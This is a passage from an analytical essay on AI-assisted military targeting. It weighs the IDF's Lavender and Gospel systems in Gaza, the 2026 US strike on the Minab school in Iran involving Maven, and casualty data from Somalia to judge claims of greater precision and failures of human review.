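The IDF's central claim in response is that it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether a person is one. It calls its information systems "merely tools for analysts", who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in IDF directives. It says that what the journalists called a system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups,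 and not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. The IDF adds that members of an organised armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities are lawful targets, and that its legal policy on this did not change during the war.

In the rest of the reply, the IDF accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields and of fighting from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. It says that it attacks only military targets and operatives, follows the rules of proportionality and precautions, and investigates exceptional incidents. According to the IDF, staff assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, not by category, and use several methods to make the estimate as accurate as possible. Commanders are said to judge proportionality on what they know before a strike, not on its results, and to call off attacks when the expected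 harm is excessive. The IDF says that staff consider the building, its surroundings, nearby civilians and critical infrastructure when they choose a bomb. It adds that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that aircraft systems calculate where trained pilots should release them, and that the "clear majority" of the munitions used are guided. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

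Much of this describes what directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both could be true if commanders relaxed the directives or officers ignored them. The IDF gives no figure for how long analysts spent reviewing each name, how many names they rejected or how often the database was wrong. The share of guided bombs in the whole campaign also doesn't show whether crews used unguided ones on the homes of junior suspects, as three officers said.

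The two accounts do conflict on prediction. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who led the data science centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also said that people make the final decisions. The lecture came before the war and the controversy, so he had no reason to shape it as evidence for either side.

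The IDF's public position then shifted somewhat. On 7 April 2024, according to UPI (2024), its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations. In June the IDF published *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026. The document names the Gospel and Lavender as two of the military's tools and disputes reports from "unidentified sources" that they select targets autonomously. *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal commentary that tries to reconcile the two sides, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

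### The Washington Post's account

The more than a dozen people Dwoskin interviewed described a less uniform practice. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock in the early days of the war, and vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. Analysts had previously needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, but commanders cut this to one when the war began. At times the only corroboration they required was that the target was male. In the Gaza division, some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. One source told the Post that halving the work was acceptable in a war, but that "they sometimes cut all the work".

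Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite this investigation in a footnote. They conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The first conclusion is too strong. Three minutes is longer than 20 seconds, but a requirement to establish only that the target is male closely matches B.'s description. Both practices could also have existed in different units or weeks.

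The second half is more persuasive. The National likewise reports that the military ran its systems at confidence levels as low as 80 per cent. Commanders also chose to keep reviews short. If 100 of the 300 soldiers had vetted Lavender's list in 12-hour shifts, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people and finished in about a month. Officers who accepted names in seconds were therefore not necessarily showing automation bias. They may have known that one name in ten was wrong and followed a procedure that allowed for it.

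Dwoskin's sources also identify faults earlier in the process. An internal audit found that some Arabic-processing software misunderstood slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell when someone meant the fruit. Soldiers also compared live photographs of people in their homes with pictures of known members. The matches seemed accurate, but some worried that nobody was checking whether the person was still active. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* examines false matches as a threat to distinction, but a correct match can also threaten distinction if the person has since left Hamas.

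### How far to rely on unnamed witnesses

The officers withheld their names because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Some admitted approving bombings based on a voice, and few people would invent something so damaging about themselves. Their testimony can establish what they did, what their superiors told them and what they believed. It is reasonable to accept that a practice existed where the Post's sources agree with +972's, as they do on the male-only check.

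Testimony from six people cannot establish how common the practices they described were. It is also unclear how many people gave the best-known quotations, since +972 attributes both the "stamp of approval" and the "coldly" remarks to B., while Arab News attributes them to two different people. Several officers said that approval to adopt Lavender's list came about two weeks into the war. Another, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If both accounts are right, the army relaxed its checks just as it was ending the strikes they governed, and far fewer people died because of the list than +972 suggests. Settling this would require strike records, because another source said that "everyone" on the list went into the tracking system a few weeks later.

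No witness could have seen enough to support +972's claim that thousands of people died because of the program's decisions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) had some evidence other than testimony, because the IDF had published material online, apparently by mistake, that included Gaza residents' personal data. It concluded that the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The files that would show how Lavender performed, such as the hand-checked sample and a log of thresholds by date, remain secret.

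### Why use a precise system in such a destructive campaign?

In late 2023 the IDF said the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Yet Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that five in six of the Palestinians killed up to May 2025 were civilians. Scholars have offered several explanations for why a military would use a system promoted as precise in a campaign that killed so many civilians.

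One interpretation is that the rules of attack mattered more than the software. Officers told +972 Magazine that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said his usual limit for a low-level commander was zero civilian deaths. The officer A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. The table applies that example to 1,000 strikes, assuming that everyone in the house dies, and compares it with a rule that allows only one other person in the house.

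| Accuracy of the list | Other people in each house | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Civilians as a share of the dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 900 | 10,100 | 92% |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 90% | 1 | 900 | 1,100 | 55% |
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

With ten civilians in each house, a perfect list would lower the civilian share of the dead by about one percentage point. Accuracy still matters to the families in the 100 houses without a fighter, because an accurate list would have spared them. But strikes under these rules would have killed civilians even with perfect identification. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made the same point to +972 Magazine, saying that the technology is a problem but humans decide how to use it.

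A second explanation is that the IDF wanted more targets. The evidence for this predates the war and comes from the people who built the systems. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, wrote in 2021 that people were a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and the machine produced 100 a day. A specialist in military AI interviewed in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* argues that AI removed a limit on earlier wars, in which the army eventually ran out of targets. On this view, precision and volume don't conflict, because a force can hit each house exactly and keep going to the next. 4S's *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, an essay from a society for the social study of science, argues that the case for AI targeting shifted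 in Gaza from accuracy to the rate of destruction. It cites the IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari, who said early in the war that the emphasis was on damage.

The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped to strike 12,000 targets. At 100 targets a day, the system would have found about 2,700 in the 27 days since the attack. Either it had become much faster, or most of the targets were already in the IDF's target bank and the software did something other than find them.

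The IDF says the tools were a real attempt to distinguish fighters from civilians. It told the Post that they had "minimised collateral damage", and Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues that finding enemy weapons faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. Parts of this are believable, since a program that recognises the cover over a buried rocket directs a bomb at a military target. The officers themselves agreed that Hamas places military assets among civilians, which would raise the toll of even a careful campaign.

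The tool for counting civilians shows how weak such an attempt could be, since a count protects civilians only if it is accurate and the limit is low. One soldier's unit had to assess about 50 buildings. Software estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connected to a nearby mast, and the unit divided that number by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a building got a green light and went to a commander for a decision. Suppose that 10,000 people normally lived in a district and the software counted 2,000, or 20 per cent. If it missed another 2,000 because they were children without phones or had flat batteries, the real figure was 40 per cent. A district average also can't show whether the remaining families are all sheltering in one building.

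The last explanation is that claims of precision make a destructive campaign look legitimate. Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, told +972 Magazine that reliance on these systems gives the destruction a veneer of rationality. The technology writer Brian Merchant said that AI provides "a rationale to be more violent". Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues at length that AI serves as political cover for killing. Viveros Álvarez, who has advised the UN on AI, describes how armed forces could excuse civilian deaths in law by saying that they believed the system was reliable. Since commanders must judge a strike by what they know beforehand, a reported accuracy of 90 per cent could help to make a mistaken attack look reasonable. Fathallah (2026), in *Algorithmic Death-World*, looks for deeper causes in Israel's settler-colonial project and its economy. These may explain why Israel had surveillance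 data on most of Gaza's residents, but not why officers spent only 20 seconds checking a name.

The public record fits the legitimacy argument only in part. The IDF has advertised the Gospel's precision, but in Lavender's case it denied that any machine identifies militants and stressed the analyst's independent examination. A force that wanted a machine's authority behind its decisions would have little reason to deny using one. The argument fits better inside the IDF, where B. found the work easier because the machine was cold. But former officials told Dwoskin that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of human sources, and commanders who didn't know a recommendation came from a machine could hardly have trusted it more for that reason.

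## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. The error resembles the earlier hypothetical example of a clinic that an old record lists as a barracks. People had made it years before any software handled it, unlike the doubtful targets in Gaza, which officers said software had produced.

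### A record that nobody corrected

The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times published in September. Bloomberg's reporters spoke anonymously with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and with more than two dozen other people. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the school operated openly and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

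In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody changed its entry in the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. US forces had the same problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some of their target data was 10 or 20 years old.

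### Three dozen people and one label

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault. Talks with Iran collapsed shortly beforehand, The New Indian Express reports, and staff at US Central Command had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. They wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on their list. Staff entered the school site into Maven under its old label, along with other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

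Maven therefore received a record that already mislabeled the school as a naval base. It presumably ranked the site highly because that label matched what commanders wanted to hit. The ranking may have been sensible for the building as it had once been.

People then reviewed the target. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a German summary of Bloomberg's findings, reports that about three dozen people were involved before the first missile launch. Lawyers checked whether the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the civilian harm. The commander had to say whether the intelligence was sufficient and the precautions adequate, and the recorded answers were yes. Investigators found high confidence in the false label at every stage.

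Having many reviewers offers little protection if they all rely on the same record. If 36 people each had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing the error, the chance that all of them would miss it would be about 2 per cent (0.9 to the power of 36). If only one of them looked at a current picture and the rest worked from the label, that chance would be 90 per cent. Not everyone in the real chain had the job of checking what the building was, so the second figure may be more realistic.

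### The strike and the dead

Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 that Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that staff at the school decided to send the pupils home and called their parents. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later. The strike came at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

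Officials cited by Bloomberg say that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify how many weapons struck the school itself, but found from satellite images that the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the preliminary findings, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The missiles apparently went where the officers sent them. The case fits Suchman's distinction between hitting a chosen target and choosing a legitimate one, and a less accurate missile might have killed fewer children.

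Sources differ on how many people died. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months verifying identities and named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media settled on 168, but reports differ on whether that figure includes everyone killed or only the children. The Associated Press gives 168 as the total, while *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report by Cohen, gives 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. In July, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

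The Airwars count is the best supported because it is based on victims' names. It may be too low, since families feared retribution for talking to outsiders and the Iranian authorities used the dead for propaganda. The counts still agree closely enough to establish that well over 100 children died.

### The investigation nobody has released

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April, Cohen reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, O'Connor writes, and it appears not to have released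 them since. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details.

An official told CNN that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is believable, but such complexity would not prevent a short admission of the basic facts. Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

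In September, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding covers Minab and a second strike, at Lamerd, that killed 22 people. On Minab, the mission said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission is not a court, and the US government rejects its assessment. The mission's reasoning rests on the duty of precautions, which a force does not meet by assuming that its software has verified the target.

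The public knows the American side of the story through what unnamed officials chose to tell reporters. Some of these officials may prefer to place the fault elsewhere, such as with Hegseth's staff cuts or a contractor's product. Their accounts are more credible where physical evidence supports them, as it does for the walls and the football pitch.

### Which failure mattered most

The false record came first, and the strike probably would not have happened without it. But every large database contains mistakes, and armed forces check targets before a strike partly to catch such mistakes. The other explanations concern why those checks failed.

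Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives a figure consistent with this, reporting that the Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work under President Biden. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, which officials blame on the staff shortage and a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's review was never mandatory but had become routine. It included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, the kind of work most likely to reveal a playground.

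The cuts also stopped work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, says Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre. But Bryant says that colleagues already knew the list was out of date, and the false label on the school had gone uncorrected even when the teams had far more people. The cuts did not create the error, but they removed a good chance of catching it, though it is unknown whether the old team would have done so.

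Haste is the explanation that officials stress most, and critics raised the same worry at a September hearing in Washington, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Checking each of 1,000 targets for four hours would take 4,000 hours, or more than a month for ten people working 12-hour shifts. A 15-minute check of each target, with one recent picture and an internet search, would take 250 hours, or just over two days for the same ten people. Haste might well explain why a rushed staff skipped the four-hour check, but it is harder to blame haste alone for the lack of a 15-minute one.

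US doctrine also leaves a procedural gap by making target vetting optional. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told reporters that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. A compulsory rule might have saved the school if nobody vetted it, but would have made no difference if someone vetted it from the same database and approved it.

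The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent information about potential targets. The officials did not know why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that there is no indication that its software failed. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

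Palantir is probably right about the contract, but its answer doesn't address the officials' complaint. People can believe that software does more than its makers intended, even when it works as designed. Some former senior officers work for Palantir inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep the software running. It would be useful to know whether any of them heard what the staff expected of the software, and whether anyone corrected those expectations.

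Several people reject the emphasis on AI. Former military officials told Albergotti in March that the blame lay with the people who gather intelligence, study satellite pictures and compile target lists. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, called the strike "a human judgement" that AI had helped with, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting as a career had declined during two decades of counterterrorism.

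They are right about where the error began. Albergotti's point about AI is weaker, because nobody had set the software to do the search he describes. By his own account, military AI was then mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets rather than to recheck fixed ones on an old list. The March defence of AI and the September criticism are also about different questions, since people wrote the false label and other people apparently trusted a machine to catch it.

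### What a belief in the machine would explain

The false record, the unread note and the cuts did not result from a belief that Maven was objective, but such a belief could explain why some staff expected warnings about old intelligence. Because Maven puts so many sources in one display, a user may assume that the software has compared them and found no conflict. The analyst's note from 2019 was in a separate system, and the screen would not have shown that it was missing.

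Even this belief is about Maven's competence, and of the five meanings of "objective" it concerns accuracy. Nobody has reported that the staff thought Maven was free of emotion or politics, and a program free of both would still have passed on the wrong label. The belief may also have a more ordinary cause, such as a trainer who promised too much or a colleague who had seen a feature in a demonstration. Investigators could find out by asking the staff what they had heard about Maven and from whom.

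The label "guard facility" is perhaps the better place to look, because it reads like a plain fact but was somebody's judgement about the building as it had stood many years before. People were treating records as facts long before AI. A modern display could strengthen that habit by showing an old entry beside live data in the same format, or weaken it by printing the date of the last check next to the label.

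One report, however, suggests that commanders overrode a computer's warnings instead of deferring to it. CNN's sources told Cohen that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about targets in Iran was badly out of date, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises an earlier CNN story, places the alerts in the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

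It is unclear whether that platform was part of Maven. If it was separate, both accounts can be true, with junior staff taking the absence of warnings in Maven as reassurance while their superiors dismissed warnings they saw elsewhere. If the warnings appeared in Maven itself, the software did at least part of what the staff expected, and the charge of overreliance is much weaker. The unreleased report could presumably settle this.

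Confidence in the platform may have made the pace look safe to people higher up. That confidence has survived the strike. On 22 September, a day after the Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's findings, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described what units achieve with Maven as "magic on the battlefield", Harper reports. But his enthusiasm does not prove what commanders believed in February.

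### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command's response to the strike includes more AI. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information to the process and tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new tools had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious they were.

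This looks like a real fix for errors like the one at Minab. A program that compared the database entry with recent pictures and business listings would have had several chances to detect the school. A proposal in War on the Rocks calls for a second system that argues against each recommendation. One objection is that two systems using the same records will make the same mistake, and the new sources partly answer it. Palantir built these features within months once there was a reason to. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely get such features because they rarely ask for them.

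Even with the repair, Maven cannot correct the authoritative database, so a false label stays there until a person changes it, and another unit may use it in the meantime. The new tools could also misjudge a school like this one. It belonged to a network for families with close ties to the Guard and other state institutions, and some of its pupils had parents who worked on the base next door. If Guard officers' cars and phones arrived at the gate every morning, software that infers a building's use from movements might have confirmed the old label.

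Staff may also rely on Maven's new check for outdated intelligence more than they relied on the one they wrongly assumed it had before the strike. Now that the check exists, they can more easily treat the absence of a flag as clearance. There is no public data on how many bad records the tools miss.

A better warning also won't help if commanders override it. If the software flagged 400 of 1,000 targets two days before a war, and clearing each one took an hour, ten people on 12-hour shifts would need more than three days. The commander could delay the attack, drop some targets or ignore the flags, and CNN's sources say that commanders ignored such flags in February. A rule that removes a flagged target from the list until a named person has cleared it would address this. The tighter procedures may contain such a rule, but the public descriptions are too general to tell.

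The command could test the whole arrangement in peacetime by adding to a practice list a few dozen records that it knows are wrong, some outdated and some plausible but false. It would then count how many the software catches, and how many the staff catch with and without the software. If the staff caught fewer with the software on, the new check would have replaced human attention instead of adding to it.

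### The Vincennes and the Patriot

Two older accidents in air defence are the usual comparisons. One happened in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Researchers disagree about what the case illustrates. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite it as an example of a crew rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system. Crootof reads it as automation bias, saying the system marked the airliner with the symbol of a fighter jet and the crew deferred to the system despite contrary data.

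Each reading may describe a different output of the same system. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. A crew could trust a wrong symbol and disregard a correct altitude within the same few minutes. The Vincennes is therefore useful evidence that people trust machines too much, or too little, only when the claim specifies which output it concerns.

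The Patriot air defence system failed in another way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a US battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide. Horowitz and Kahn trace this and another Patriot accident partly to the habit of relying on the automatic settings.

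At Minab, a general instruction to trust the machine more or less would have done little by itself, because Maven and its users were working from the same false record, and somebody had to look at the place again. By contrast, greater trust in the altitude readings could have saved the airliner, and greater doubt about the classification could have saved the Tornado. This kind of error can also happen without AI. Crootof points to an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and to the Kabul strike of 2021. In her view, operators in both cases read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed.

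The Minab strike refutes the general promise that a human in the loop, or even three dozen of them, will reliably stop a strike on a school that is visible from space. A single case can also reveal a way of failing that designers had not considered, such as staff relying on a feature that does not exist. But it cannot establish an error rate. If Minab was the only one of the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days with a badly wrong record, the rate was below 0.01 per cent. If one record in a hundred was wrong, there were 130 such targets. A strike on an empty warehouse with an old label attracts no investigation, and if a check with Maven saved another school that day, no reporter would have heard of it.

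Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. The Pentagon normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, and in the third, analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. For Minab, they completed the first two within a week. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered the third stage as of early July, more than four months after the strike. One official said that the internal investigation was meant to replace it.

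## What casualty records show about the claim of greater precision

Casualty records cover many strikes, so they might show whether AI support makes strikes in general more or less dangerous to civilians. Suppliers say it makes them safer. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether a force with AI support harms fewer civilians per strike, or per legitimate target it hits. The two measures can differ because a force that often bombs empty buildings by mistake may harm few civilians per strike but many per legitimate target.

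### Error rates and total harm

Suppose a force without the software attacks 50 targets a day and 5 per cent of them are wrong, which makes 2.5 errors a day. With the software, it attacks 1,000 a day and 2 per cent are wrong, which makes 20 errors. The claim of greater precision is true in this example, but the force hits eight times as many wrong targets. Because it attacks twenty times as many targets, it would have to cut its error rate to a twentieth of the original, or 0.25 per cent, to stay at 2.5 errors a day.

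The comparison changes if the faster force stops sooner. If there are only 1,000 targets in the whole war, the slower force needs 20 days and makes 50 errors, while the faster one finishes in a day and makes 20. This is the best version of the argument that faster targeting shortens wars and saves lives. The argument fails if staff refill the target list every night, since the faster force would have made 60 errors by the end of the third day. Manson similarly warned in her interview with Bateman that a force that wants only speed and scale from AI could cause more casualties.

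Strikes on the right targets also kill bystanders. If one in ten of these strikes kills a civilian nearby, the slower force kills about 5 bystanders a day and the faster one about 98. Better identification does not change that proportion, which depends on the weapon, the time of day and the number of deaths a commander will accept, as in Gaza. The Arab Reform Initiative essay concludes that better accuracy "will not reduce civilian harm" because doctrine and strategy are the other half of the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because hitting fewer wrong targets would spare people if the number of strikes and the rules stayed the same.

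### The data a fair test needs

A fair test would compare strikes that staff planned with the software to similar strikes planned without it. Researchers would need to know what the software did in each case, which rules applied, what the target was, how many people lived nearby and who died. They would also need a record of the strikes that staff called off. Civilian casualties also depend heavily on the setting. Manson reports an argument within the US military that less accurate algorithms would be acceptable in a naval war with China, because civilian ships would have had time to leave. Poor software used at sea could therefore have a better civilian casualty record than excellent software used in a city.

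*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of US strikes in which Maven's algorithms helped is still classified. The military may not even have recorded it. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped to find them. One strike, on a parked car, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence. When reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication" that anyone had used it, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The spokesperson later said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes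 Moore meant, so a researcher could not count the death as evidence for or against the software.

Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the war in Iran, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, so there are few strikes without it for comparison. Official casualty figures are also becoming scarcer. US Africa Command has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia this year but stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

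### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia was one of the first places where the US military tried Maven. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were based, in December 2017. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (The Intercept, 2026) compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date and the two years after. The first three rows below give the counts as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the last row is derived from them.

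| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The article attributes the increase partly to other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases.

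Most of the additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher toll per strike. The second figure is uncertain because the numbers are small. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about 9, and one in five of the 153 later strikes is about 31. Even if the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap of this size roughly one time in four. The figures do not support the claim of greater precision, but they are only weak evidence that strikes became less precise.

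The rules for strikes changed in the same period. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules would probably raise the toll per strike whatever software the analysts had. They also took effect before December 2017, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. Airwars could reduce this problem by comparing only the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the following year, although this would leave even fewer strikes in the sample.

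Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes fits Maven's aims of finding more targets and working faster, but it fits the new rules at least as well. The Pentagon reported 14 strikes in 2016, 35 in 2017 and 45 in 2018, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The larger jump came in 2017, when Maven was in Somalia for only the last weeks of the year. Amnesty International dates the escalation to April 2017.

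Maven was also not always used after it arrived. The special operators in Somalia disconnected it at first, and Kraus writes that they only later found it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles. Strikes from the months when it was disconnected are not evidence for or against it. Manson also reports that the first models' detection accuracy was at times below 10 per cent, so even a perfect study of those years would reveal little about the software of 2026.

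People made such a mistake themselves in one strike from the "after" period. On 1 April 2018, an American drone attacked a pickup truck in Somalia and killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes how a task force watched live video and logged every adult male who got in or out. The team mistook the woman and child for one man, and the Pentagon's investigators found that it had followed standard procedures. A program that counted passengers well might have prevented the strike. The two deaths presumably appear in the total for the years with Maven, although people misread the video.

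Changes in reporting could also have raised the later count. The Intercept (2020) reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and that Airwars presented its own database in February 2020. Just Security's *Breaking the Silence on Civilian Casualties* says Amnesty's researchers interviewed witnesses and studied satellite images of five strikes between April 2017 and December 2018, in which they documented 14 civilian deaths. If investigators looked harder in the later years, recorded deaths would have risen even if actual deaths had not.

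How well sourced the individual reports are also matters. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, counts at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in cases confirmed by the US or supported by at least two credible sources. The Somalia analysis counts at least 104 in four years. Unless Airwars has since upgraded many cases, the analysis must include deaths that rest on a single source or that someone other than the US may have caused. An article in Hiiraan Online also criticises Airwars for treating some strikes as possibly American when the only source mentions unnamed international partners.

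Official figures are no better for testing the claim. According to the same Airwars page, the US has acknowledged only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty told The Intercept (2019) that it was "just not plausible" for 110 strikes to have killed 800 people, none of them civilians. If the military records almost no civilian deaths in either period, its figures cannot show an improvement even if there was one.

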